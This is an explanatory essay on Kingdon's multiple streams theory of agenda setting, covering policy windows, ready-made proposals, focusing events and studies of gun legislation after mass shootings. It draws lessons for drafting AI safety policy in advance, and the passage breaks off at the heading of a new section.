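# Policy windows and ready-made proposals: Kingdon's multiple streams theory and its lessons for AI safety policy

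## What Kingdon studied and what he concluded

The multiple streams framework is a political science theory of why governments take up some subjects and ignore others, and why they then consider only a few of the possible remedies. The American political scientist John W. Kingdon set out its main ideas in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which Pearson reissued in 2013 with an epilogue on health care. He argued that change becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, specialists already have a workable proposal for it, and the political moment favours action. These conditions rarely coincide for long. Later scholars formalised the theory and gave it its present name. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

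People who work on AI safety policy draft rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), often before any legislature has asked for them. Under Kingdon's theory, this early drafting is almost necessary for influence, but much of it is wasted effort if he was wrong. Kingdon drew his evidence from American health and transport policy in the 1970s, and one of his health cases is the easiest introduction to the theory.

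### Health maintenance organisations

A health maintenance organisation, or HMO, charges its members a fixed sum in advance and provides the care they need. It therefore has a financial reason to keep them well and avoid needless treatment, whereas a doctor who bills for every visit earns more when patients come more often.

According to the campaign group Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), prepaid group practices operated for years before they were called health maintenance organizations, while the American Medical Association and others attacked them as socialist. Paul Ellwood, a paediatric neurologist unhappy with American medicine, came to think that with some adjustment these practices could remake the whole system. He published the new name in a 1971 article, "Health Maintenance Strategy".

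By then the idea had reached the government. Officials in Richard Nixon's administration wanted a low-cost health initiative. The costs of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for the old and the poor, were climbing. Ellwood's proposal needed little federal money and relied on private organisations, which suited a Republican administration. The idea began to rise after he got talking to an official on an aeroplane, and within weeks it had become a presidential proposal.

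Kingdon thought the chance meeting mattered less than the conditions around it. Ideas, Kingdon wrote, "come from anywhere", and an idea's prominence depends on how receptive the government is to ideas of that type. Officials who were looking for a cheap, market-friendly health initiative would probably have come across prepaid group practice some other way, since it had been around for decades and its supporters were easy to find. If the same two people had shared a flight in a year when the administration wanted something else, their conversation would likely have led to nothing.

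That is a counterfactual, and a single case can't prove it. The meeting may well have determined the timing, and perhaps also whose version of prepaid care the administration adopted. Kingdon allowed for this. Even after sorting his cases into patterns, he still found "considerable doses of messiness, accident, fortuitous coupling, and dumb luck".

### The interviews and the case studies

Kingdon complained that political scientists of his day knew something about how governments decide issues but much less about "how they got to be issues in the first place". To find out, he conducted 247 interviews in four waves between 1976 and 1979, 133 in health and 114 in transportation. He spoke with congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists, researchers and others in and around the federal government who worked on these subjects for a living.

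The figure of 247 counts interviews rather than people. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, describes the work as panel interviewing, in which the researcher returns to the same respondents. This let Kingdon track changes in attention without relying on people's memories of when they first started to care about a subject. If hardly anyone mentioned a subject in the first wave and many did in the third, he could see that interest had grown.

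He added 23 case studies, which included proposals that stalled as well as proposals that advanced. Among them were HMOs, airline deregulation, and the attempt to make barge operators pay for the waterways they used. The two policy fields differed in public visibility. He remarked that open-heart surgery means more to most people than Lock and Dam 26 at Alton, Illinois.

This is a lot of evidence for qualitative research, but it has limits. It covers one national government and two fields, and the interviews record what insiders believed was on the agenda and why. Kingdon also built his theory from this material, so its fit with his own cases is not an independent test.

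### Agendas, alternatives and the decision agenda

Kingdon defines an agenda as the list of subjects that officials, and the people outside government who work closely with them, are paying serious attention to at a given time. Alternatives are the courses of action they seriously consider for a subject on that list. For example, the cost of medical care might be on the agenda, and the alternatives could include regulating hospital charges, encouraging HMOs, introducing national health insurance, or leaving things alone.

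Kingdon treated the agenda and the alternatives separately because he found that different people shape them. Presidents, their senior appointees, prominent members of Congress, parties and the press have the most effect on the agenda. Academics, career officials, congressional staff and analysts in interest groups have more effect on the alternatives, and they mostly work out of public view. A president can draw attention to medical costs but is unlikely to design a prepaid health plan himself. Somebody like Ellwood does that, and the president's staff choose from the proposals such people have produced.

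Kingdon also divides the agenda in two. The governmental agenda is the set of subjects officials are paying attention to, and the decision agenda is the smaller set on which a decision is imminent. Many subjects stay on the governmental agenda for years. Kingdon wrote that a problem's chances of reaching the decision agenda are "dramatically increased if a solution is attached", which matters a great deal for anyone thinking of drafting a bill early.

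### The garbage can model

Kingdon took the idea that solutions can exist before the problems they end up solving from *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Cohen, March and Olsen. They based their model largely on studies of universities, which they called "organized anarchies". The members of a university have inconsistent goals, don't really understand how the institution gets its results, and drift in and out of decisions as other demands on their time allow. Cohen and colleagues thought that people in such places don't usually make decisions by noticing a problem, listing the options, comparing them and choosing.

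Cohen, March and Olsen proposed that problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities arrive more or less independently of one another. A choice opportunity is an occasion, such as a hiring or a contract, on which the organisation has to produce something it can call a decision. They compared it to a garbage can into which people throw the problems and solutions they happen to be carrying. The outcome depends on what else is in the can and how soon someone takes it away.

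On this view a solution is "an answer actively looking for a question", and its proponents do the looking. A firm that sells computers, for example, seeks out payroll departments that could use one instead of waiting for them to discover the need. Kingdon explained, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, that people produce and debate solutions out of self-interest, to keep a job or expand a unit, and not in response to a particular problem.

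Cohen and colleagues also turned the model into a computer simulation, with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. It runs on "energy", which is roughly effort:

- Each choice requires as much energy as all the problems currently attached to it require together.
- In each period every participant works on one choice, the one nearest to completion among those open to that participant. The program likewise attaches each problem to the accessible choice nearest to completion.
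- The program multiplies the participants' energy by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6. They supply 5.5 units per period, so 3.3 units count, or 66 over the whole run.
- When the energy spent on a choice reaches the amount required, the organisation has made that decision.

Under the heaviest load, each of the twenty problems requires 3.3 units of energy, or 66 in total. The organisation has exactly that much, so it could solve every problem if no energy were wasted, but in the simulation a lot is. The organisation often completes a choice before any problem has become attached to it, or after the problems have moved to another choice, so it makes decisions without solving many problems.

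The simulation supports Kingdon less than one might expect. The verbal theory matches particular solutions with particular problems, but the program leaves out this matching and represents the entire supply of solutions with that one coefficient. It can show how organizations make decisions without solving problems, but not whether people who prepare an answer in advance do better than those who don't, so the evidence for that has to come from real cases.

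Kingdon kept the independent streams and still assumed no fixed order of events, but he changed the list of streams. He kept problems, turned solutions into the policy stream, and added a politics stream because a national government has to take account of elections and public moods. He dropped the separate stream for participants because the same person can be active in several streams. He also turned choice opportunities into policy windows, and saw rather more organisation and less anarchy in Washington than the original label implies.

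Some of these changes have drawn criticism. Howlett and colleagues (2015), in a passage quoted in the collection *Policy Windows*, complain of a "rather awkward mix of stream and non-stream metaphors" and suggest that choice opportunities could go back to being a stream. That objection is mostly about tidiness, but Mucciaroni reports a more serious one, that the approach stresses temporary constraints over lasting ones. A theory about moments of opportunity can easily leave out permanent obstacles such as the separation of powers, which remains after a hostile committee chairman retires.

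### Streams, windows and coupling

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to see as problems needing action. Medical bills, for example, can rise for years before anyone in government treats them as something to fix. Statistics can change officials' minds, and so can a focusing event, such as a disaster, that is sudden and visible and draws attention to a problem.

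The policy stream consists of the proposals that specialists develop, criticise and revise, often before anyone in power asks for them. Kingdon described researchers, budget officials and congressional staff trying out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Many proposals are abandoned during this slow process of making them familiar and acceptable, which he called "softening up".

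The politics stream consists of the public mood, organised interests, and changes of government or legislature. Kingdon thought public opinion sometimes pushes a government to act but more often stops it from doing something.

A policy window is a limited period in which advocates can get a proposal seriously considered. A change in the problem stream or the politics stream usually opens it. One policy analyst Kingdon interviewed compared advocates to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who will not ride it if they aren't ready to paddle when it comes (quoted in Crossley 2022, *The opening of a policy window*). In Kingdon's words, "The opportunity passes if the ready alternative is not available." Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that policymakers' attention often lurches to another problem before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch, so the solutions may have to exist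 already. They add that most windows for major change close without producing any.

Coupling means joining a proposal to a problem and to a favourable political moment. Policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, reputation or money in promoting a proposal, often do this. Ellwood fits the description well. The problem was rising medical costs, the proposal was prepaid group practice, and the political moment was favourable because the administration was looking for a cheap initiative.

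A ready-made proposal is one that its supporters have drafted, that specialists judge workable, and that decision-makers know about before a window opens. Before the flight, Ellwood had worked out his idea and could point to existing group practices as evidence that it was feasible, but no official had heard of it.

Kingdon set out to explain which subjects get attention and which alternatives officials consider, but not how bills are finally enacted. He warned that setting the agenda and getting one's way are "two very different things". Later writers have tried to extend his account. For instance, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when government formally selects one idea from among competing ideas.

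Nixon's health proposals show how wide the gap between reaching the agenda and becoming law can be. The HMO proposal took weeks to reach the president's programme and then years to get through Congress, which passed the Health Maintenance Organization Act at the end of 1973. *Policy Escalation* recounts the history of two ambitious plans Nixon announced to expand access to health insurance. Both had his backing and a prominent place on the agenda, but Congress enacted neither.

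## How policy proposals are developed before they are needed

Prepaid group practice was decades old when Richard Nixon's officials took it up. Kingdon thought most serious proposals have a similarly long history, which takes place in what he called the policy stream.

### How specialists develop ideas

Kingdon used the term "policy community" for the congressional staff, officials, academics and interest-group analysts who specialise in a subject. They have different employers and often want different things, but they read each other's work and argue with each other.

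A policy idea usually starts out vague. Someone mentions it to colleagues or puts it in a paper, others point out its flaws, and the author or somebody else revises it and tries again. In extracts reproduced by the University of Utah, Kingdon compares this to natural selection in the "primeval soup", the mixture of molecules that existed before life. Ideas bump into each other and combine, and a few last. He thought change came less from wholly new ideas than from new combinations of old ones.

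Emissions trading, for example, combined two existing ideas, pollution limits and markets. A government sets a limit on total pollution, issues permits that add up to that limit, and lets firms buy and sell them.

Kingdon saw self-interest behind many solutions, and *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) also mentions the wish to help somebody get elected. But Kingdon didn't think the arguments merely disguised these interests. He observed that lobbyists "marshal their arguments as well as their number", so a weak case can hurt a proposal even when its backers are powerful.

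Most ideas fade, but the few that specialists still take seriously form a short list, and officials who want to act generally choose from it. The specialists have to agree on which proposals are worth discussing, but not on which is best. Several proposals may address the same problem, so getting one onto the short list typically takes time and a willingness to try many tactics, according to the Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*.

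### The survival criteria

Kingdon found that the proposals that last tend to meet five criteria:

- The proposal is technically feasible, meaning that it would work if the government implemented it.
- It fits the values of the specialists in the field.
- Its expected cost is tolerable.
- The public, or the part of the public that matters for the subject, is likely to accept it.
- Elected politicians are reasonably likely to be receptive.

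Cap and trade, a form of emissions trading, shows how an idea can fail on each of them. In 2009 and 2010 Congress considered a bill that would have put a declining limit on American greenhouse gas emissions. Fehsenfeld (2021) examined this bill and three other attempts to make long-term policy in Congress in *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy*.

A trading scheme is feasible only if the regulator can measure what each firm emits and so check whether it holds enough permits. Measurement is fairly easy for a large power station but hard for a herd of cattle, so specialists might keep the idea for electricity and drop it for farming. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a similar contrast in Britain, where feasibility was less of an issue in privatising telecoms than in privatising rail. The American bill was strong on feasibility, since according to Fehsenfeld studies had indicated that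 cap and trade was technically sound.

Conflicting values could have stopped emissions trading much earlier. An economist may like permits because they encourage firms to cut pollution wherever that is cheapest. Someone who thinks polluting is wrong may object to letting firms buy the right to do it, however well the market works. If most environmental specialists had taken that view, emissions trading might never have spread beyond a few economics seminars.

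Changes that make a proposal's costs more acceptable can make it unacceptable on values. Cap and trade can cost the treasury little, but it raises costs for firms that burn fossil fuels and probably for their customers. The bill's sponsors made many concessions to industry to reduce its resistance. These concessions lost them support among environmentalists, and a major grassroots coalition withdrew its backing.

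Kingdon noticed that worries about cost often lead specialists to produce scaled-down versions of an idea. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington organisation, promoted more federal money for energy research, a much more modest proposal than cap and trade. Congress raised the annual budgets for this research by 1.5% at a time when the Trump administration wanted to eliminate them.

In surveys from 2009, large majorities of voters supported action on climate change but ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. A politician who voted for the cap and trade bill would annoy some well-organised industries and please voters who cared more about other issues.

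Elected politicians ultimately killed the bill. It passed the House of Representatives narrowly, but the Obama administration stayed out of the effort, and party leaders declined to bring it to a vote in the Senate.

This case is better evidence for the last two criteria than for the first three. It is also unusual because the bill passed one chamber. Specialists mostly apply the criteria in advance and drop ideas they expect to fail, so there is no vote for researchers to study. Fehsenfeld, a retired businessman who now researches policymaking, studied only four cases and calls his conclusions tentative.

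Proposals can also succeed without meeting all the criteria. Fehsenfeld found that public pressure for the Clean Air Act of 1970 was so strong that Congress passed it almost unanimously despite its admitted flaws. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a study of China by Zhu in which technical infeasibility helped a proposal. Because the bureaucracy couldn't deal with it by routine means, it drew the outside attention needed to change the rules. They caution that this is a single case.

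### Why softening up takes years

Even when a proposal meets the criteria on paper, its supporters still have to persuade the people who apply them. In this process, called softening up, they introduce bills, give speeches and hold hearings, then amend the proposal in response to the reaction and try again. Kingdon wrote that this often takes years and "may be endless".

Part of the delay comes from the number of people involved, who are spread across many organisations and have different objections. Answering one objection may create another, as the sponsors of cap and trade discovered. Evidence also takes time to gather, and when staff change jobs, their successors have to learn the subject from the beginning. More money can pay for more papers and meetings, but it probably can't quickly make a cautious committee lawyer comfortable with an unfamiliar idea.

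Policymakers' attention can shift much faster because it doesn't require this kind of agreement. Brookings notes that policymakers at every level face more problems than they have the attention or resources to deal with. A plane crash can put aviation safety at the top of a minister's list in one morning, and a banking scandal can displace it the next week. Specialists who start work on the morning of the crash are unlikely to have an agreed proposal by the time the scandal breaks.

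Cairney and Zahariadis suggest that attention to a problem may itself depend on a solution, rising and lasting only when policymakers know that one exists. A minister has little reason to keep talking about a problem that nobody knows how to fix. If they are right, softening up prepares for a burst of attention and may also help to sustain it.

### What readiness consists of

A proposal's readiness has several parts, and some take much less time to produce than others. The table uses emissions trading as the example. Kingdon did not divide readiness this way, and the judgements about speed are inferences from how the policy stream works.

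| Part of readiness | What it would include for emissions trading | Can people produce it after a window opens? |
|---|---|---|
| An analysed idea | Who needs permits, how many to issue, and the likely effect on prices | Rarely, unless they can combine existing ideas |
| Legal text | Definitions, duties, penalties and the regulator's powers | Often, if the analysis is already done |
| Evidence of feasibility | Results from a working scheme | Not from a new trial, but perhaps from abroad |
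| Known sponsors | Legislators who will introduce the bill and bargain for it | They can find names quickly, but not trust |
| Familiarity among staff | Committee and agency staff who understand the scheme and its weak points | Only superficially |

Legal text is probably the easiest part of a proposal to produce quickly. Congress employs lawyers who draft bills full time, and Fehsenfeld found that presidents' administrations helped draft the major laws he studied. But before lawyers can write a clause, someone else has to settle the policy questions, such as whether a power station or the company that mines its coal should need a permit.

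Evidence is harder to produce quickly, because a trial may need three years of data. Supporters can sometimes use results from other countries instead. Fehsenfeld, drawing on work by Lovell, notes that foreign examples are especially useful for demonstrating technical feasibility, since other governments have often already made the policy work. These results may apply less well if the other country's regulators have more staff or stronger powers.

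Sponsors can appear quickly after a disaster, when many legislators want their names on a bill. Fehsenfeld cites Grossmann's finding that compromises in Washington depend on a limited set of people in Congress and the executive branch who have trusted each other for a long time. A new sponsor without those relationships may be able to introduce a bill but not negotiate the compromises needed to pass it.

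Familiarity with a proposal also takes time to build. A committee aide can read a briefing in an afternoon but learns which objections are serious by hearing them over several years. A proposal can sometimes do without this familiarity at first, though, as the HMO plan did.

Early drafting is still useful. Writing a full bill forces its supporters to make choices that a policy paper can avoid, and it gives critics something specific to criticise, so the draft helps with softening up as well as providing a text for later use. But a polished bill is less ready than it looks if no staff member has read it and no legislator will sponsor it, because drafting is the part of the work that other people could most easily have done later.

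### Tight and loose communities

How specialists are organised also affects how quickly ideas develop and how new they are likely to be. Kingdon found that the health specialists he interviewed formed a closer community than the transport specialists, who tended to divide into separate groups for rail, road, air and water. People in a close community come to think about their subject in similar ways, while in a fragmented one, people working on railways may not know or care what people working on barges have proposed.

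Zahariadis later argued that these differences affect how quickly ideas develop and how new they are. In a small, consensual community that restricts membership, familiar ideas can advance quickly while new ones develop slowly. In a large, competitive and open community, a new idea is more likely to take off suddenly, but existing policies may also change only slowly and in minor ways.

A close-knit policy community can probably agree on small changes more easily than radical ones. If thirty people know each other well and already agree on most things, they can approve a small extension of current policy over a few phone calls. Someone with a radical idea has to persuade the same thirty people and has nobody else to try. Kingdon noted that well-established communities may resist initiatives from less experienced advocates. In a looser community, an outsider who fails to persuade one group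 can try another, but politicians may then hear several incompatible proposals with no agreement on which would work.

The size of the policy system probably matters as well. Cairney and Zahariadis describe Henstra's study of local emergency planning, in which one determined person kept attention on a neglected subject long enough to get a decision to invest $100,000 in emergency equipment. One person is much less likely to manage this in a national health system, where many more specialists and organisations have to accept the idea.

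### Instrument constituencies

Kingdon largely treated the policy community as a single group. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, think this hides an important difference between people who care about a problem and people who care about a solution. Climate scientists, for instance, may spend their careers defining the problem of climate change without favouring any particular remedy. Other people are committed to a remedy and will apply it to whatever problem comes along.

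Mukherjee and Howlett call this second group an instrument constituency, a term they take from Voss and Simons. It is a network of people attached to a particular policy tool, such as emissions trading. They may be academics, consultants, officials, businesspeople or campaigners, and they needn't share a political outlook or even agree on what the problem is. Environmental economists promoted emissions trading alongside consultants, think tanks and firms that hoped to do business in the new permit markets. Some believed in the tool, some saw a career in it, and many probably did both.

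Specialists do much of the work of preparing a proposal. Someone has to keep working on an idea through the years when no politician wants it, and a person who has built a career on emissions trading is more likely to do that than someone with a passing interest in air quality.

The danger is that officials who have to act quickly will choose a tool because it is available, even if another would suit the problem better. A tool with established supporters will probably have evidence, draft rules and experts ready to advise, while a more suitable tool may have none of these. A hurried official can reasonably choose the first without acting in bad faith. Once the government has used that tool, there is more evidence about it and more people know how to run it, so it is even more likely to be chosen next time.

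Kingdon's criteria offer only limited protection against this, since a tool can be feasible, affordable and popular and still be the wrong one. Trading makes sense for carbon dioxide because it makes little difference to the climate which power station cuts its emissions. Some other pollutants mainly harm people who live near the source. A trading scheme for one of those could reduce total pollution but worsen the air in a neighbourhood where the local factory had bought more permits. People committed to trading might recommend such a scheme anyway.

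Mukherjee and Howlett add that instrument constituencies step back while politicians decide, then return when officials implement and evaluate the policy. The people who promoted a tool may therefore help judge whether it worked. They are likely to know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

It's hard to say how often officials choose the wrong tool. Mukherjee and Howlett propose a way of thinking about policymaking but leave much of the testing to later research, and the 2009 cap and trade bill shows that a well-established constituency can lose. Officials who prefer the available tool are also not necessarily making a mistake, because people have already found many of an older tool's faults, whereas a purpose-built alternative may have faults that nobody has discovered. A mistake is more likely when specialists have developed only one proposal, because officials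 then have nothing to compare it with.

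## What opens a policy window and what closes it

*Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) explains that nothing in the policy stream can open a window. Specialists can keep a better design for pollution permits ready for years, for example, but it has to wait for a change in the problem or politics stream.

### Problem windows and political windows

A problem window opens when an indicator such as unemployment gets much worse, or after a focusing event such as a plane crash. Feedback showing that an existing programme isn't working, such as complaints or a bad audit, can also open one. Herweg and colleagues add that a government is very likely to act if it thinks the problem threatens its re-election.

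Somebody usually has to argue that a condition is a problem. American air was dirty long before Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. According to Fehsenfeld, campaigners inside and outside Congress published best-selling books, held meetings around the country and used several serious pollution incidents to focus public attention.

A political window opens when the government changes, seats in the legislature shift between parties, or the national mood swings. The national mood means what politicians believe the public wants, so it can swing with how they interpret an election result, even if few voters have changed their minds.

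Each kind of window favours different proposals. In a problem window, officials start with the problem and look for a solution. After a series of train crashes, for example, a transport minister wants a measure that would have prevented them. A plan for automatic brakes has a good chance of being adopted, while a plan for cheaper fares will probably have to wait, even if it is popular.

In a political window, the winners start with their programme and look for a problem it fits. A party that has just won an election by promising less regulation will look for things to deregulate. An adviser with a plan to free railways from price controls can point to years of complaints about slow freight. Those complaints give the new government a reason to do what it already wanted to do, even though they are no worse than before the election.

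Problems and politics often combine to open a policy window. Rising medical costs helped put health maintenance organisations on Nixon's agenda, but a proposal to address the same costs with government-run clinics might have failed under a Republican administration.

People who draft a proposal in advance don't know which kind of window will open first. In a problem window, they need to explain convincingly how the proposal would prevent the harm in the news, and in a political window, they need to show that it fits what the winners already believe. One bill can sometimes suit both windows if its supporters prepare both arguments.

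### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Kingdon also noticed that some windows open on schedule. Governments write budgets every year. Some laws expire on a fixed date unless renewed, which gives legislators a chance to expand, amend or abolish a programme. Elections, such as the American midterms of November 2026, have known dates even though their results are uncertain. Other windows open without warning, as when an airliner crashes or a freak election result removes several powerful committee members.

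Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, combined these two distinctions into four types.

| Type of window | What opens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine political | A scheduled procedure | The annual budget |
| Discretionary political | A politician's decision to take up a subject | A member of parliament calls for the death penalty after newspapers report several murders |
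| Spillover problem | A window that is already open for a related subject | A debate about acid rain turns to nuclear power |
| Random problem | An accident or crisis | A reactor accident |

A predictable window gives a proposal's supporters time to find sponsors and arrange hearings. Opponents can also prepare for it, so supporters are likely to face more competition. An unpredictable window gives a bigger advantage to people who have a proposal ready.

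Howlett expected the types of window most closely tied to fixed procedures to occur most often. To test this, he counted how often six subjects came up in Canada's House of Commons between 1977 and 1992: Indigenous affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, capital punishment, acid rain and nuclear power. He totalled the mentions for each of 183 periods of about a month and compared them with newspaper coverage, unemployment, violent crime and the dates of scheduled political events.

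He found the most evidence for routine windows. Mentions of all six subjects rose around throne speeches, in which a Canadian government announces its plans for a new session. Mentions of five subjects correlated with budgets, and mentions of four correlated with conferences of the prime minister and provincial premiers. Combined mentions of the six subjects also tended to rise in the months before and after elections.

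Most of these correlations are weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two series move exactly together, the strongest is 0.27. Howlett counted any correlation above 0.072 as statistically significant, but the usual cut-off for a series of 183 points is about 0.145. Only eight of his eighteen correlations reach that level, one of them barely.

Howlett found fewer discretionary windows. Newspaper coverage of capital punishment ran about two months ahead of mentions in Parliament, with a correlation of 0.34, as one would expect if politicians were responding to public concern. He also thought that rising crime led to more mentions of drugs, but this looks doubtful. The correlation is 0.21 when drug mentions follow crime by seven months and -0.24 when they follow it by six, and it's hard to see why one month would reverse the effect.

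Howlett found no evidence of random windows, which he took as support for Kingdon's view that such windows are rare. He used spectral analysis, which breaks data collected over time into regular cycles of different lengths. If subjects came up purely at random, no cycle should stand out, but some did for every subject. Mentions of acid rain, for example, peaked about every six and twelve months.

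This is the weakest part of the study. Parliament has holidays, so mentions of almost any subject will fall in summer and rise again in autumn, whatever put it on the agenda. People also keep talking about a reactor accident for months, so mentions in one month resemble those in the next, and the series won't look random even though nobody could have predicted the accident. Howlett cautions that he had only six cases and that random windows may exist in other subjects.

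The study gives some reason to think that scheduled events matter, but it can't show that surprises don't. It also measures mentions in Parliament, not what happened to any proposal. A single accident might account for few of the mentions in fifteen years and still lead to the most important law of the period.

### Spillover from one subject to another

Kingdon used "spillover" to describe how a window in one subject makes a window in a similar subject more likely. His main example was transport. Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, then loosened its controls on trucking and railways in 1980. The coalition that had won on airlines could turn to the next industry with a simple argument that if competition worked for airlines, it should work for trucks too.

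Howlett looked for spillover by checking whether related subjects came up in the same months. The correlation was 0.52 for Indigenous affairs and the constitution and 0.10 for acid rain and nuclear power. He found no correlation between drugs and capital punishment. He concluded that spillover windows "may be quite common", but three pairs are weak evidence for that, especially since only one shows a strong link. The two subjects in that pair also partly overlapped, because Canadian leaders in the 1980s were negotiating over the place of Indigenous rights in the constitution.

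Even so, spillover gives people with a ready-made proposal more chances if they also watch subjects other than their own. A rule on testing frontier AI models, for example, might be considered as part of a cybersecurity bill. It might then have to change to suit that bill, and it could lose provisions unrelated to hacking.

### Why windows close

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close, often quite soon after they open:

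- **Officials think they have addressed the problem.** They may have passed a law or set up a new agency. It doesn't have to work, because attention can move on before anyone knows whether it has.
- **They try to act and fail.** After the cap and trade bill died in the Senate in 2010, members of Congress had little reason to spend more time and goodwill on another attempt. Congress passed no major climate law until 2022.
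- **Events move on.** The crash or scandal drops out of the news, or a new one replaces it.
- **People change.** A minister who cared about the subject loses office, or a sympathetic committee chairman retires.
- **No alternative is available.** Officials want to do something, but nobody can offer them a proposal they are willing to adopt.

Supporters of a proposal can do a lot about the last of these by preparing early, but much less about a minister's retirement or a war that dominates the news.

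Preparation can also close a window too soon. Suppose a chemical plant explodes and two proposals are ready, one for voluntary safety guidelines and one for compulsory inspections. The guidelines are easier to agree on, so the government may adopt them first and announce that it has dealt with the problem. The people who wanted inspections then have to wait for another accident to reopen the window.

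Fehsenfeld still sees a strong case for modest proposals, because windows open to different degrees. In 2009, he argues, conditions were right for more federal spending on energy research but not for cap and trade. A group that had prepared only the larger measure would have achieved nothing. It is probably best to prepare both a modest and an ambitious version, though the group must then decide which to push while the window is open, and may choose wrongly.

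Fehsenfeld also recommends moving quickly when both major parties are willing to act. Public pressure can fade, so he would have legislators pass a flawed law and correct it later. Congress did this with the Clean Air Act, which it amended several times with support from both parties. The Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010 shows the limits of that advice. It passed with only three votes from Republican senators. The 2016 election opened a window for its opponents, and the first Trump administration weakened the law by changing regulations and appointing officials hostile to it.

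### When disasters change the agenda

A disaster can open a problem window, but disasters of similar size can have very different political effects. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their policy area. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, often to try to expand the issue or contain it.

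After an oil spill, for instance, environmental campaigners try to expand the issue by saying every tanker carries the same risk, while the shipping company tries to contain it by blaming one careless captain. Depending on which side persuades legislators, the agenda may come to include the design of all tankers or little more than the clean-up.

Birkland attributes the differences between cases to the nature of the events and the make-up of the policy communities around them. Brookings, summarising his work, says an event is more likely to have an effect if the public already cares about the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to mobilise.

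These conditions help explain why a hurricane might lead to less new regulation than a far less damaging oil spill. An oil spill has an obvious culprit, and environmental groups already exist to campaign about it. Nobody causes a hurricane, though weak building codes may have made the damage much worse. People who have lost their homes are busy finding somewhere to live, and few belong to an organisation that lobbies for better codes.

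Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. With only four types of event, it is hard to separate the effect of organised groups from the effect of the event itself. Oil spills and hurricanes differ both as events and in the groups organised around them, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Still, the book gives good reason to doubt that a disaster's size alone opens a policy window. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia article, also describes focusing events as working differently at different times and in different policy areas.

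### Gun laws after mass shootings

The best data on what happens after focusing events come from American gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers all fifty states over about twenty-five years, ending in 2014. Its data include 20,409 firearm bills, 3,199 of which became law, and 169 mass shootings. Each shooting killed at least four people, had no connection with gangs, drugs or other crime, and was not mainly an attack on the killer's own family.

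They compared the number of bills and laws in a state before and after a shooting with the numbers in other states over the same period. This design is stronger than a set of case studies because mass shootings are rare and erratic enough for their timing to be close to random. The researchers checked whether 32 economic, demographic and policy variables predicted where shootings would happen, and only unemployment did. They also repeated the analysis with invented shootings in years when none had occurred, and found no effect.

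A mass shooting led to about 15% more firearm bills in that state the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Yet mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of American gun deaths. By the study's rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting produced as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Each extra hour of gun-related coverage on the national evening news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the separate effect of the news is uncertain.

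The results for bills fit Kingdon's account of focusing events well. The number of new gun laws, however, rose by 9% across all states, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The researchers then grouped the states by which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, not significant |
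| Gun laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, not significant |
| Laws that loosen gun restrictions | Up 115% | Down, not significant |
| Laws that tighten gun restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

After a terrible shooting, Republican legislatures roughly doubled the number of laws they passed that made guns easier to own or carry. In these states, during these years, shootings helped opponents of stricter gun laws more often than supporters, many of whom expect such events to help their cause.

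These findings call for some caution. To determine whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions, Luca and colleagues had two people read a summary of it, and they used only the 37% of laws that both readers classed the same way as one or the other. The estimates for tightening laws are also imprecise, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect. Legislatures controlled by either party did pass more tightening laws after shootings that killed ten or more people, but this result rests on only eleven cases. The method also misses any response that was the same across the whole country.

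The response to a shooting can be mixed. In February 2018, a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Within weeks, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21. The next year it passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in schools, which one Republican legislator said "allows the good guys to stop the bad". Legislators who agreed that school shootings were a problem could still see more guns as the solution.

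Voters don't seem to have been asking for looser gun laws, at least where the shootings happened. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they occurred. But a state legislature answers to many other counties, and a party with a comfortable majority may not worry about a loss of that size in one of them.

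Luca and colleagues suggest that organisation helps explain the result. Supporters of gun rights were more likely to write letters and give money, and groups favouring gun control had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. The study can't show whether Republican legislators were responding to this pressure or acting on their own beliefs. Either way, the legislators in power decided how to use the attention that the shootings drew to guns.

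Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expects the balance to change, because campaigners for stricter laws are now better organised and "ready to promote specific policies" whenever guns are in the news. He may be right, but his study didn't measure how well either side had prepared. Even well-prepared campaigners would still face the obstacle that a Republican legislature can decline to vote on a gun control bill.

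The gun results suggest that it is risky to draft a bill and wait for a disaster. A serious accident with an AI system could lead one legislature to require safety tests for frontier models, and another to offer developers subsidies and lighter rules because it concludes that its country needs to build better AI faster. Developers' lobbyists may well have a bill of the second kind ready too.

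## How a proposal gets attached to a problem and becomes law

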